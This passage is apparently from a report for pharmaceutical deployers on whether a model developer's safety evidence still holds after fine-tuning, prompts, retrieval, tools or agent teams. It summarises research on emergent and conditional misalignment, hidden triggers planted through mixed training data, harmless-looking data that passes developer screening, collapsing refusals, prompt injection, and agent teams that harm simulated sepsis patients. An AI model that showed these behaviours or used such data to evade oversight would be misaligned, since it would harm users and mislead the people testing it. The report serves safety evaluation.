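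Other researchers attribute the damage to particular training examples that conflict with the safety training. Fraser and colleagues cite work that found lists, bullet points and mathematical formats the most damaging, which would be a problem for a laboratory whose reports are full of them. But Guo and colleagues found similar damage whether they used the examples that conflicted most with safety training, those that conflicted least, or a random selection. Choosing examples carefully may therefore not be enough to protect a model.

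### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can change behaviour other than refusals. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. The model then gave malicious advice and argued that AI should enslave humans, in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. A misaligned model behaves in harmful ways that its developers did not intend.

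*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to a set of harmless questions about 20% of the time, while the original never did. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. The fine-tuned models usually still refused openly harmful requests, so a deployer that tested only refusals could have approved them.

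The control experiments help explain the effect. Models trained in much the same way on secure code did not become misaligned like this, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user in the examples had asked for it, for instance to teach a security class. Betley and colleagues concluded that the intent implied by the examples matters as well as their content. A malicious assistant would write code with a hidden flaw, but a helpful one could provide the same code for a security lesson.

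Later research supports this explanation. A language model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its training text, and fine-tuning on harmful answers seems to strengthen the unpleasant ones. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) compared four open-weight models before and after this fine-tuning. Afterwards, internal features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation were stronger, while those for safety and the model's identity as an assistant were weaker. Artificially strengthening individual features made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting them in misaligned models returned their behaviour almost to normal.

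Few deployers would train a model on sabotaged code, but other researchers have produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous tips for extreme sports. Some drug companies may have similar data. If a laboratory's past reports routinely blamed the analyst for failed tests without evidence, a model trained on them might become misaligned more broadly. The evidence for this risk is weaker, because most of the harmful training sets came at least partly from other language models. Vetter and colleagues found that human-written web documents about villains and domination did not reliably cause misalignment, although artificial questions and answers based on the same documents did. Reports written by the laboratory's staff are probably a smaller risk than reports drafted by another model.

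### Mixing good data with bad

Diluting bad fine-tuning examples with good ones can leave misalignment that the usual test questions rarely reveal. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the usual questions. But when the system prompt asked for the answer in a format that resembled code, the rate was 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1.

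Training on good examples afterwards did not solve the problem either. Models trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations could pass the standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembled the code. In another experiment, 20% of the training set was fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was normal recipes without fish. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when someone said they were bored on a fishing trip. Dubiński and colleagues still think dilution and further training can be worthwhile, since both often reduce misbehaviour, but they warn against treating a clean result on the standard questions as proof that the misbehaviour is gone.

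Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found in *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026) that adding good examples to the training data can even make bad ones take effect. They trained the open-weight model Qwen3-8B on 970 examples of an assistant exploiting the way a task is graded instead of doing it well, all under a system prompt that told it only to pass the grading. Under that prompt, the trained model gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of questions, up from 4.3% before training. When they replaced about 80% of the examples with the model's own normal answers to similar tasks under a standard system prompt, the rate rose to 15.7% under the grading prompt but was only 4.5% under the standard one.

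A harmless version of the experiment shows the cause more clearly. Clarke and colleagues told a model always to reply in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A second copy, trained only on these lists, never replied in German. When the training data also included 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the copy replied in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to no others.

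With only the first set, the model cannot tell whether the trait (German) goes with the task (listing numbers) or with the cue (the name). The task is a much larger part of each example, so the model mostly links the trait to the task, which does not come up in normal conversation. The added lists show the task without the trait, which leaves the name as the explanation. Clarke and colleagues put this in a simple statistical model:

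L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

L is the share of the trait that the trained model shows when the cue is present. n_p is the number of examples from the source with the trait, n_c is the number of clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the others, from 0 to 1. The original model's influence has the same effect as adding *a* examples with the task alone and *c* examples with the cue alone, none of them showing the trait. With the values Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration (a = 50, c = 1,500), 5,000 examples from the source and no clean data give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 0.76, close to the 0.72 they observed.

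The formula has exceptions, since enough of the original examples can sometimes pass on the trait without any clean data. The language experiments also used two small models and datasets that the researchers built for the purpose. But the researchers found the same pattern with old-fashioned bird names and in a program that classifies handwritten digits, so it is probably not specific to one dataset.

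Suppose the laboratory fine-tuned the model on careful reports from one site and careless reports from another, each headed with its site's name. The model might learn to be careless only when it sees the second site's name. Reviewing each set separately, or testing a model trained only on the careless reports, could miss this. The laboratory would have to test the model trained on the combined reports, using prompts from both sites.

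### An audit of public fine-tunes

Most of these experiments used training sets chosen by researchers. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) instead examined models that other people had fine-tuned and published. They started with the roughly 2,700 derivatives listed on Hugging Face for four popular small models, and used keywords to narrow these to about 1,300. A language model then scored how well each derivative's description documented its task, method, data and safety. Han and Takahashi picked a varied selection from the top scorers, kept those based on Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, and added a few larger models.

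They ran 15 public benchmarks on each model and on the original it came from. They also tried a patch that needs no further training. It finds an internal direction in the original model that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, then uses that direction to slightly change the weights of every derivative. The table gives average safety scores out of 100, where higher is safer. Its last column shows how the patch changed a separate score for answering harmless requests.

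| Original model | Fine-tunes tested | Safety of original | Safety of fine-tunes | Safety with patch | Patch's effect on answering harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | 55.8 | 50.9 | 59.3 | −2.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4 | 64.0 | 64.7 | 68.2 | −1.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 64.6 | 66.0 | 67.2 | −4.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4 | 55.0 | 52.7 | 58.3 | −7.6 |

Average safety fell in only two of the four groups. The smallest Llama's average loss of 4.9 points is somewhat inflated because one of its eight "fine-tunes" is the raw model, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. Without that model, the average loss is about 3.1 points.

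The fine-tuned models varied widely around the averages. One Llama fine-tune lost 14 points and another gained 6. A Qwen model trained to call tools gained 18 points on safety but lost almost 30 on answering harmless requests, so it may have been refusing more requests of every kind. The task named in a model's description was a poor predictor of how its safety had changed.

The patch raised average safety above the original model's in every group. When Han and Takahashi also counted help with cyberattacks, willingness to answer harmless requests and general ability, the patch recovered about 55% of the overall loss for the small Llama models and 36% for the small Qwen ones. Three of the fine-tuned Llama models got worse overall, so a deployer would still have to test a model after patching it.

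The sample does not represent fine-tuning in general, because it favours well-documented models and includes some whose makers had deliberately weakened the safeguards. The three models that judged the answers all agreed on only 22% of them, so differences of a point or two mean little. The audit shows that the direction and size of the change after fine-tuning are hard to predict, but it does not show how often ordinary fine-tuning does harm.

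### Careful fine-tuning and the checks services make

Careful methods can reduce the damage. Fraser and colleagues had a Llama model answer the Alpaca and Dolly questions, then fine-tuned it on those answers. This did far less harm than training on answers written by people, and one pass through the Dolly questions made the model slightly safer. But a model trained only on its own answers will not learn the laboratory's style, so the method is most useful for showing that new content causes much of the damage.

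Another approach is to add examples of refusals to the training data. When Qi and colleagues mixed 500 safety examples into Alpaca, the worst-score rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo was 19.7% instead of 31.8%. That was still well above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning, and 1,000 examples did not lower it further.

Engineers can also limit how far training moves the weights. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2025) analyses both approaches in theory and treats each as a compromise between safety and skill at the new task. In the *AsFT* (2025) experiments, a method that restricts movement in directions likely to damage safety kept the rate of harmful answers low over a wide range of learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the weights), while two methods based on adding safety data worked only within a narrow range. Guo and colleagues found that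 training a small added set of weights also gave some protection, but the protection weakened as the amount of data grew.

A seemingly protective measure can make a model more misaligned during fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an experiment in which Drake and Eberstadt steered a model away from a misaligned persona while retraining all its weights. Misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 51%, apparently because the training overcompensated for the steering.

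A deployer that fine-tunes through a developer's API cannot rely on the developer's data screening to catch such problems. OpenAI screened customers' training data for harmful content in 2023, according to Qi and colleagues, and Fraser and colleagues described similar screening for GPT-4o in 2025. But Alpaca and Dolly contain nothing harmful for a filter to find. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) notes that harmless examples that weaken safety are harder to stop for this reason. In an experiment in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, lists of numbers written by a misaligned model could make another model misaligned, even after the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations such as 666.

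Screening, like other monitoring by the developer, may also conflict with a drug company's need for confidentiality. Qi and colleagues suggest that services could add their own safety examples to every customer's training set and test the finished model before handing it over. Testing is the better check because it does not depend on spotting dangerous examples beforehand.

### Whether the amount of training predicts the harm

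If more training reliably did more damage, a deployer could fine-tune lightly and keep most of the developer's evidence. Some evidence supports that premise within a single training run. Fraser and colleagues found that unsafe answers increased with further passes through the data or stayed at the higher level. Betley and colleagues found that misalignment in an open-weight Qwen model grew steadily after about 40 training steps. The model was still improving at its coding task during this period, so stopping early would not have been a simple fix.

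Qi and colleagues found that extra passes through the training data did not always make a model more harmful, perhaps because overtraining also made it worse at carrying out harmful requests. With the same data, larger adjustments to the weights and smaller batches of examples generally did more damage to safety. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several learning schedules in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* and found none that clearly gave better behaviour for a similar fit to the training data.

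The amount of training is a much worse guide to changes in safety when the data differ. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on either 6,000 examples of secure code or 6,000 of insecure code, and only the insecure code made it broadly misaligned. Every run in Clarke and colleagues' grading experiment had 970 examples and the same number of training steps, yet the runs with fewer bad examples turned out worse. Han and Takahashi found only a weak link between how far fine-tuning had shifted a model's internal direction for refusal and the model's overall losses. One Qwen model lost 13 points for safety although its refusal direction had hardly moved.

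A deployer therefore cannot use a limit based on the amount of training, such as the European Commission's one-third compute rule, to determine whether the developer's safety results still apply. The laboratory would use four times as many reports as the 100 examples that undid the refusals in Guo and colleagues' models, yet its training would still fall far short of the Commission's threshold. GAMP 5 fits the evidence better because it is based on the kind of change, but it still lets the buyer rely on the supplier's tests of the standard product, which is too optimistic.

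### What to test again

A deployer should treat the developer's refusal rates as results for a different model. It needs to repeat those tests on the fine-tuned version, in every category the developer used. It should also test harmless requests, since a model can become safer by refusing more of everything. Because a model can pass every refusal test and still give malicious advice, the deployer should also ask ordinary questions about subjects outside the fine-tuning data. Some of these questions should copy the format, headings and names in the training examples, since hidden problems are most likely to appear there.

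Evidence about the model's knowledge seems to survive fine-tuning better than evidence about its refusals. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10% while refusals collapsed. But general ability fell by more than nine points on average in both of Han and Takahashi's groups of small models, so the deployer should test a sample of the skills its task requires. The developer's findings about what the model can do with its safeguards removed will probably survive a small fine-tuning run, because they do not depend on refusals.

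How much of this testing the laboratory needs depends on how it uses the assistant. If its chemists can only submit test data and receive a draft report, they have little opportunity to ask for anything dangerous, and a short check that the assistant still refuses dangerous requests might be enough. Invented results and claims about causes that the data don't support would deserve far more attention. An assistant open to the public would need the full set of tests after every training run, including runs that repeat the same data and settings.

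Most deployers could not write hundreds of harmful requests in 11 categories or judge the answers reliably. The developer already has such tests. A summary of the original model's scores is of little use to a deployer who has changed the weights, so the developer would help more by supplying the tests and the scoring method. The deployer could then test both the original and the fine-tuned model and compare their scores.

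## Whether prompts, retrieval and tools count as minor changes

A deployer that does not change the model's weights avoids the damage fine-tuning can do. It would also have less to do under the GAMP tiers, because its prompts, documents and tools would count as configuration, one category below custom code. The drug industry has good reasons to treat configuration as lower risk, but those reasons depend on how ordinary software works.

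### Settings and instructions

*Critical Thinking, Not Categorization*, a paper from the laboratory instrument maker Waters, quotes a 1997 definition that describes configuring a product as "filling in the blanks" without altering the basic program. McDowall gives examples such as writing the entries for a drop-down menu, switching a function on or off, and building a report from standard parts. The supplier wrote the code behind each of these options and could test it before selling the product. Ashworth adds that setting a parameter leaves far less room for mistakes than writing 1,000 lines of code.

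A product with 20 on/off settings has about a million combinations. No supplier tests them all, but the supplier can list the settings and say what each should do. Nobody can do this for prompts, because a model that recognises 50,000 different tokens can receive about 10⁴⁷ different instructions of only ten tokens. Most are nonsense, but the developer has not decided in advance what the model should do with the rest. It trained the model to follow instructions in general, so a new instruction can produce behaviour that nobody listed, built or tested.

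In some ways a prompt is more like the scripts that GAMP 5 counts as custom code than like a setting, because it is also text that a customer writes to make a product do a particular job. A prompt's effects are harder to predict than a script's, because a script has a fixed grammar and a programmer can trace what each line does. Some prompts work like settings, such as an instruction to use British spelling, but a deployer cannot tell from the length or tone of an instruction how much else it will change.

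The system prompt is also only part of what the model reads. Retrieved documents, tool descriptions and messages from strangers can all affect the answer. EMA defines a prompt to include any text given to the model, some of which users may never see.

### Three lines in Grok's prompt

Grok, a chatbot that replies to posts on the social network X, began behaving differently in July 2025 after a few sentences were added to its prompt. Its maker, xAI, is both developer and deployer. According to the company's statement, reported in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, an update to software upstream of the chatbot late on 7 July added outdated instructions to the prompt. Grok then posted replies with Nazi references, some of them unprompted, and xAI switched it off about 16 hours after the update. The company said the cause was independent of the underlying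 language model.

xAI experimented with the instructions and traced the problem to three lines, which the software developer Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply "just like a human" and be engaging. A reviewer might have questioned the first line, but the other two look harmless. In xAI's account, they made Grok match the earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, when it should have answered responsibly or refused.

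xAI said it normally tests a new model alone and then with Grok's system prompt and tools. The update changed the prompt, so those test results no longer applied, even though the weights were the same. A drug company's change control is meant to catch this kind of update before it goes live.

xAI, which gave this account, had an interest in blaming outdated code, and it had also been changing Grok's prompt on purpose. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported a new instruction to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased. The Decoder described New York Times tests that found xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions by 11 July. Answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left. A deployer can therefore change a model's behaviour a great deal with a prompt and still not get exactly the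 behaviour it wants.

Web search caused a related problem. When users asked the newer Grok 4 for its surname, it had none, so it searched the internet and found a viral meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". The fault appeared after the content of the web changed, although nobody had changed the model or its instructions. Willison quotes xAI as saying that it dealt with this by adjusting the prompt.

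### Retrieval from safe documents

A laboratory would not let its model search the open web for procedures, and might expect a store of approved documents to make the model safer. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, tested this on 11 models. They asked 5,592 harmful questions, once without documents and once with the five most relevant Wikipedia paragraphs and an instruction to use only those. A separate model judged whether each answer was safe.

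Retrieval markedly changed the behavior of eight of the 11 models, generally for the worse. Unsafe answers from Llama-3-8B rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. Harmful content in the documents explains little of this, because 94.7% of the retrieved sets contained no harmful answer. Given only the safe sets, Llama-3-8B still gave unsafe answers 7.9% of the time. GPT-4o's rate rose from 3.6% without retrieval to 11.4% with safe documents, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's barely changed, from 0.3% to 0.7%.

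An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers and found two patterns. Some models used harmless information for a harmful purpose, for example by turning a passage about police use of GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. Others ignored the instruction to use only the documents and drew on what they had learned in training. The researchers suspect that safety training does not carry over well to summarising sources. However, the two conditions also had different instructions, so the wording may have caused part of the increase.

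A newer experiment, *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026), gives a more mixed result. It put 346 harmful questions to five small open-weight models under four conditions: no documents, documents that included the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and random safe documents. Every model gave unsafe answers most often when the documents included the answer. When the documents were only on the same topic, three models had unsafe-answer rates roughly equal to or below their rates with no documents, one was slightly worse, and Qwen-2.5-7B was clearly worse. Random documents gave the safest results, partly because the models replied that they lacked the information. Long prompts alone therefore do not seem to cause the increase in unsafe answers.

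Adding safe documents does not make every model less safe, but a deployer cannot predict the effect from tests without retrieval. Of the five models, Qwen was the third safest without documents and the least safe with relevant ones.

*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) directly compares retrieval with a change to the weights. The study tested four small open-weight models, the same models with access to Wikipedia or the web, and versions with weights edited to remove refusals. The table shows refusal rates for three of the models on one test of biased requests and one of harmful requests. In the last column, the system also had instructions to consider safety before searching and again before answering.

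| Model and test | Original model | Weights edited to remove refusals | Original with Wikipedia | Original with web search | Wikipedia and safety instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, bias | 80% | 74% | 50% | 46% | 78% |
| Gemma 3, bias | 96% | 75% | 52% | 53% | 63% |
| Qwen 2.5, bias | 90% | 13% | 79% | 58% | 90% |
| Llama 3.2, harm | 98% | 79% | 86% | 88% | 97% |
| Gemma 3, harm | 98% | 75% | 79% | 78% | 83% |
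| Qwen 2.5, harm | 96% | 6% | 68% | 55% | 84% |

Neither adding a search tool nor editing the weights is reliably the smaller change. For Llama and Gemma, adding a search tool reduced refusals of biased requests more than deliberately editing the weights to remove refusals. For harmful requests, editing the weights reduced refusals more in all four models. Safety instructions usually restored some of the lost refusals, but for GPT-4o-mini with Wikipedia they lowered refusals on the harm test from 85% to 76%.

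### The format of a tool description

Merely describing tools to a model can change how often it refuses harmful requests. In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B the same harmful requests in two settings. It refused 58% of them as a chatbot, but 3% after the researchers added a role description, instructions for using tools and a list of the tools.

To find the cause, they measured how well a signal inside the model separated harmful requests from harmless ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The chatbot scored 0.927. The score was 0.933 with the role description, then fell to 0.891 when they added the instructions for using tools and to 0.740 when they also added the tool list. A chatbot prompt of the same length scored 0.916, so length was not the main cause.

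Software usually describes tools to a model in a schema, a structured format with brackets, field names and data types. When Pan and colleagues rewrote the same descriptions as plain text, the score recovered to 0.885. When they kept the schema but replaced the meaningful words with invented ones, it reached only 0.776. The format lowered the score more than the content did, perhaps because the model had learned in training to associate schemas with taking action. Two other small models showed the same pattern. An engineer validating ordinary software would have little reason to list the format of a tool description as a risk.

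### More capability from the same weights

Configuration can also make a model better at its task, and at tasks the deployer never intended. The estimates that Williams and colleagues cited come from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, which expresses each gain as the extra training compute needed to match it. Many of the techniques involved fine-tuning, but some of the largest gains came without it. Asking a model to reason step by step improved performance on many benchmarks as much as using more than nine times the training compute. Showing it a few solved examples had the same effect as using more than 26 times the compute on one benchmark.

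These are rough figures from other researchers' results on old models, and each applies to particular benchmarks. They still give an idea of how much a model can change without triggering the European Commission's one-third rule, which counts only training compute.

Recent results on scaffolding disagree about the size of the effect:

- The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects results on coding tasks. In the survey's figures, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 33.6% and 53.6% of the tasks depending on the scaffold, while the newer Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 stayed between 73.2% and 77.6%.
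- *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites much larger gaps for fairly recent models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with one scaffold and 34% with another, and GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%.
- In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the scaffold accounted for only 0.3% of the variation in whether a model solved a coding task. It mattered more for cost, since one model used twice as many tokens per solved task with one scaffold as with another.

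The kind of task may explain some of the disagreement. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) cites a comparison of ten models in which better models gained less from scaffolding when repairing specific faults, but more when doing open-ended work on a codebase. The token budget can matter too. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models solved about 8% of the institute's cybersecurity tasks only when their budget was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A developer that tests for dangerous abilities with a weak scaffold or a small budget could therefore underestimate what a customer will get from the same weights.

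### Teams of agents

A deployer can also divide a job among several copies of one model. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams on tasks where safety conflicted with a business goal. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was meant to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so catching 95% of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients would cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to give up one goal or compromise on both.

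The basic team had a manager and eight programmers, each responsible for one part of the program. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and no more than about 5 for the other two. But when the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the gaps for the others were between 12 and 17 points. A model that works safely in a team on one task may therefore not do so on another.

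Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed that it was harming patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often than single agents. Accounting for these behaviours reduced the single agent's average advantage from 24 points to 4. However, the model that read the transcripts knew how each run had ended, which could have influenced its judgements. The same behaviours also explained much less of the gap in the news task.

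Neither group chats nor having agents review each other's work reliably helped, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification from the manager with a designated safety lead who could change any part of the program. A drug company's quality unit has similar authority over other departments' work. The study covers only Claude models and pairs of goals deliberately chosen to be incompatible, so the gaps may be smaller in ordinary work. Still, both arrangements used the same weights, so every agent in the team had the same safety training as the agent working alone.

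### Limits that make a model easier to trust

The same freedom lets a deployer make a system safer than the model alone. Pan and colleagues built a safeguard that requires no retraining. It first judges each request using plain-text tool descriptions, and passes it to the normal system only if it seems safe. Across four models, the average refusal rate for harmful requests rose from 23.8% to 70.6%. The success rate of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read, fell from 25.6% to 2.5%.

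Narrowing a system does not always make it less useful. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* gives an example in which reducing a model's tools from 15 to two raised its success rate from 80% to 100%. The consultancy EY advises drug companies to use generative models in manufacturing only under strict constraints, including a defined prompt structure for drafting deviation reports.

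Deployers can enforce a limit with ordinary software whatever the model writes, but a model may not follow a limit set only in the prompt. The models in An and colleagues' study often broke an instruction to use only the supplied documents. If the laboratory's model must name the cause of a failed test, the software could reject any answer other than one of 12 approved codes or "undetermined". The laboratory would then have 13 possible outputs and could count the errors for each. The database could also allow the model's account to read one sample's results but not change them.

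Limits like these restore much of what makes configured software manageable, because the deployer can list what the system is able to do. The model can still choose the wrong code from the approved list. The limits may also require a little custom code, which GAMP would put in category 5. Ashworth accepts that a very complex configured component can be more likely to contain faults than a very simple custom one. Ten lines of code that block every unapproved output are probably less risky than a two-page prompt that tells the model to produce only approved ones.

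### Better predictors than a change of weights

A change to the weights is a good reason to repeat a developer's safety tests, but it is a poor guide to how much damage a system could do. The features in the table are better guides, and they fit the questions a drug company already asks about severity, probability and detection.

| Feature of the configuration | Lower risk | Higher risk | Main effect |
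|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Reads the results for one sample | Changes records or releases batches | How severe an error can be |
| Exposure to untrusted input | Approved procedures only | Web pages, outside emails or public posts | How probable a failure is |
| Autonomy | One draft, which a chemist checks against the data | Many steps without a check | Whether anyone notices in time |
| Freedom of output | A choice from a short list | Free text or code | Whether tests can cover the likely errors |
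| Division of work | One agent, or a team with a safety lead | Several agents, each responsible for one part | Whether anyone checks the whole result |

No experiment has ranked these features against changes to the weights across real deployments, so the case for their importance rests partly on reasoning. Permissions seem the most important because they limit the harm from a failure, whatever its cause. A fine-tuned model without tools might refuse fewer harmful requests than before, but it cannot alter a test result. If the laboratory lets an unmodified model read suppliers' emails and edit records, one email with hidden instructions could lead the model to corrupt a batch record.

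The features are also riskier in combination. A model that reads untrusted text but can only produce a draft may mislead a chemist, who has a chance to catch the error. The chemist loses that chance if the model can also act on what it reads without waiting. The laboratory should therefore treat new permissions, a new source of text or the loss of a human check as a major change, even if it takes one line in a settings file. It cannot approve changes of wording without review either, because two of the three lines that xAI blamed would have looked like advice on style.

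## What deployers can learn about a model and about changes to it

A laboratory can review its own prompts and settings, but it did not train the model, and if it uses an API, it cannot stop the developer from changing the model. Drug companies depend on their suppliers in much the same way. They rely on a supplier's testing only after assessing the supplier, and they use change control to keep that evidence valid. Both steps require information that only the supplier has, and model developers generally give their customers less of it than a drug company would expect.

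### What a supplier assessment covers

A supplier assessment is mostly about how the supplier works. The drug company asks how the supplier writes specifications, reviews and tests its code, trains its programmers, records faults and approves releases. An auditor may then check a sample of records to see whether staff follow these procedures. The company also asks about security, subcontractors and how long the supplier will support each version. The better the answers, the more of the supplier's tests the company can accept without repeating them.

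The current Annex 11 requires the company to have a formal agreement with the supplier, decide based on risk whether to audit it, review the documents supplied with off-the-shelf software, and check that the product meets the company's own requirements. The draft revision of July 2025 would strengthen the company's duty to oversee suppliers, according to the European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*. The annex would grow from five pages to 19 and have a separate section on suppliers, according to the standards and consulting organisation NSF. GMP Insiders' *2025 EU GMP Draft Updates* notes that the annex would also explicitly cover cloud services.

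Under the new Section 7 of the draft Annex 11, a company that relies on a supplier's work would remain fully responsible for that work. *Draft Annex 11 Section 7*, a blog post by a quality professional, calls this "the death of liability transfer". Depending on the risk, the company would audit the supplier or assess it thoroughly, then monitor its performance against agreed targets. The company would have to be able to access the supplier's documents from its own site and explain them to an inspector. Its contract would cover incident reports, audits and the supplier's help during inspections. *Draft Annex 11 Section 6*, from the same blog, says that buyers of off-the-shelf systems could not rely solely on the vendor's documents.

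A laboratory would struggle to meet these conditions with a foundation model. As a small customer of a very large company, it has little power to demand an audit or change a standard contract. It could explain the developer's test results to an inspector only if the developer had described the tests in enough detail.

### What developers tell their customers

When developers release a new model, they publish their evaluation results in a report called a system card. The card usually covers the model's general abilities, its refusals, its knowledge of dangerous subjects and any signs of deception. The laboratory can learn from the card which problems the developer looked for and how the model scored. The laboratory will probably find nothing about whether the model misreads tables of test results, and it cannot inspect the records behind the scores.

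In the EU, Article 53 of the AI Act also requires model providers to give documentation to companies that build AI systems on their models. The laboratory would probably qualify for its drafting system, but not if its staff only used a ready-made chat product. The documentation must give these companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. The required contents include:

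- the tasks the model is meant for and the uses its provider allows
- its release date, architecture, number of parameters and licence
- the format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs
- the technical means needed to build it into a system
- the type and origin of its training data, where applicable

This list does not include test results. Providers of models with systemic risk must record their results in a separate file for the EU's AI Office, and customers do not receive that file. Providers may also withhold trade secrets from the customer documentation. A provider could therefore supply every listed item and still leave the laboratory with little evidence that the model works well.

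The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out practical steps for meeting this duty. A provider that signs the transparency chapter commits to publishing contact details for requests and normally answering system builders within 14 days. It also commits to keeping the documentation for each version for ten years after the model's release. Meta declined to sign the Code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

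The table compares the usual questions in a supplier assessment with what a deployer can normally get from a large model developer.

| Question for the supplier | What the developer usually provides | What the deployer still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| How did you test the product? | A system card with scores and some description of the methods | The test records, and tests of the deployer's own task |
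| What did you make it from? | A public summary of the training data | The data, and whether they included the test questions |
| What faults do you know about? | Public accounts of some serious failures | A list of known faults in the version it uses |
| How do you control changes? | Version names, release notes and retirement dates | A full account of each change and its effect on existing uses |
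| May we audit you? | Security certificates and, at some companies, reports by outside assessors | Direct access to development records |

### Scores for transparency

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their models, from training data sources to the effects of the models' use. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. Part of the fall may come from changes in the scoring, because the researchers revised the indicators and, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), made several of them harder to meet.

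IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36. These seven include the developers whose models a drug company is most likely to consider. They disclosed the least about training data, computing power, and how people use their models after release.

Developers disclosed more about testing, but customers often could not rely on what they disclosed. Developers commonly left out details an outsider would need to repeat a test. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. If a model has already seen the questions, its score may reflect memory more than ability. The laboratory would want to know the extent of this overlap before accepting a high score on chemistry questions as evidence that the model can interpret the lab's results.

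The index measures public disclosure, so it may understate what a large customer could learn under a confidentiality agreement. Developers also get credit for disclosing a practice, whether or not the practice is good. A drug company could not use the score as grounds for approving a supplier, but it could use the published answers to fill in part of its supplier questionnaire and see what to ask next.

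The three most transparent companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. They may disclose more because business customers ask for more information, though three companies are weak evidence for this. IBM's score suggests that most developers withhold more than commercial secrecy requires.

### Outside assessors in place of customer audits

A developer with thousands of business customers could not host a separate audit for each one. Drug companies sometimes share the cost of auditing an ordinary supplier, and a few AI developers have begun to let in outside assessors whose findings many customers could use.

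In October 2026, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it would let evaluators see the information and share reasoned conclusions. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. But Anthropic can require redactions in predefined categories and decides what falls within them, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

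A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table gives the main terms. It draws on that announcement and on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the terms quoted by the newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

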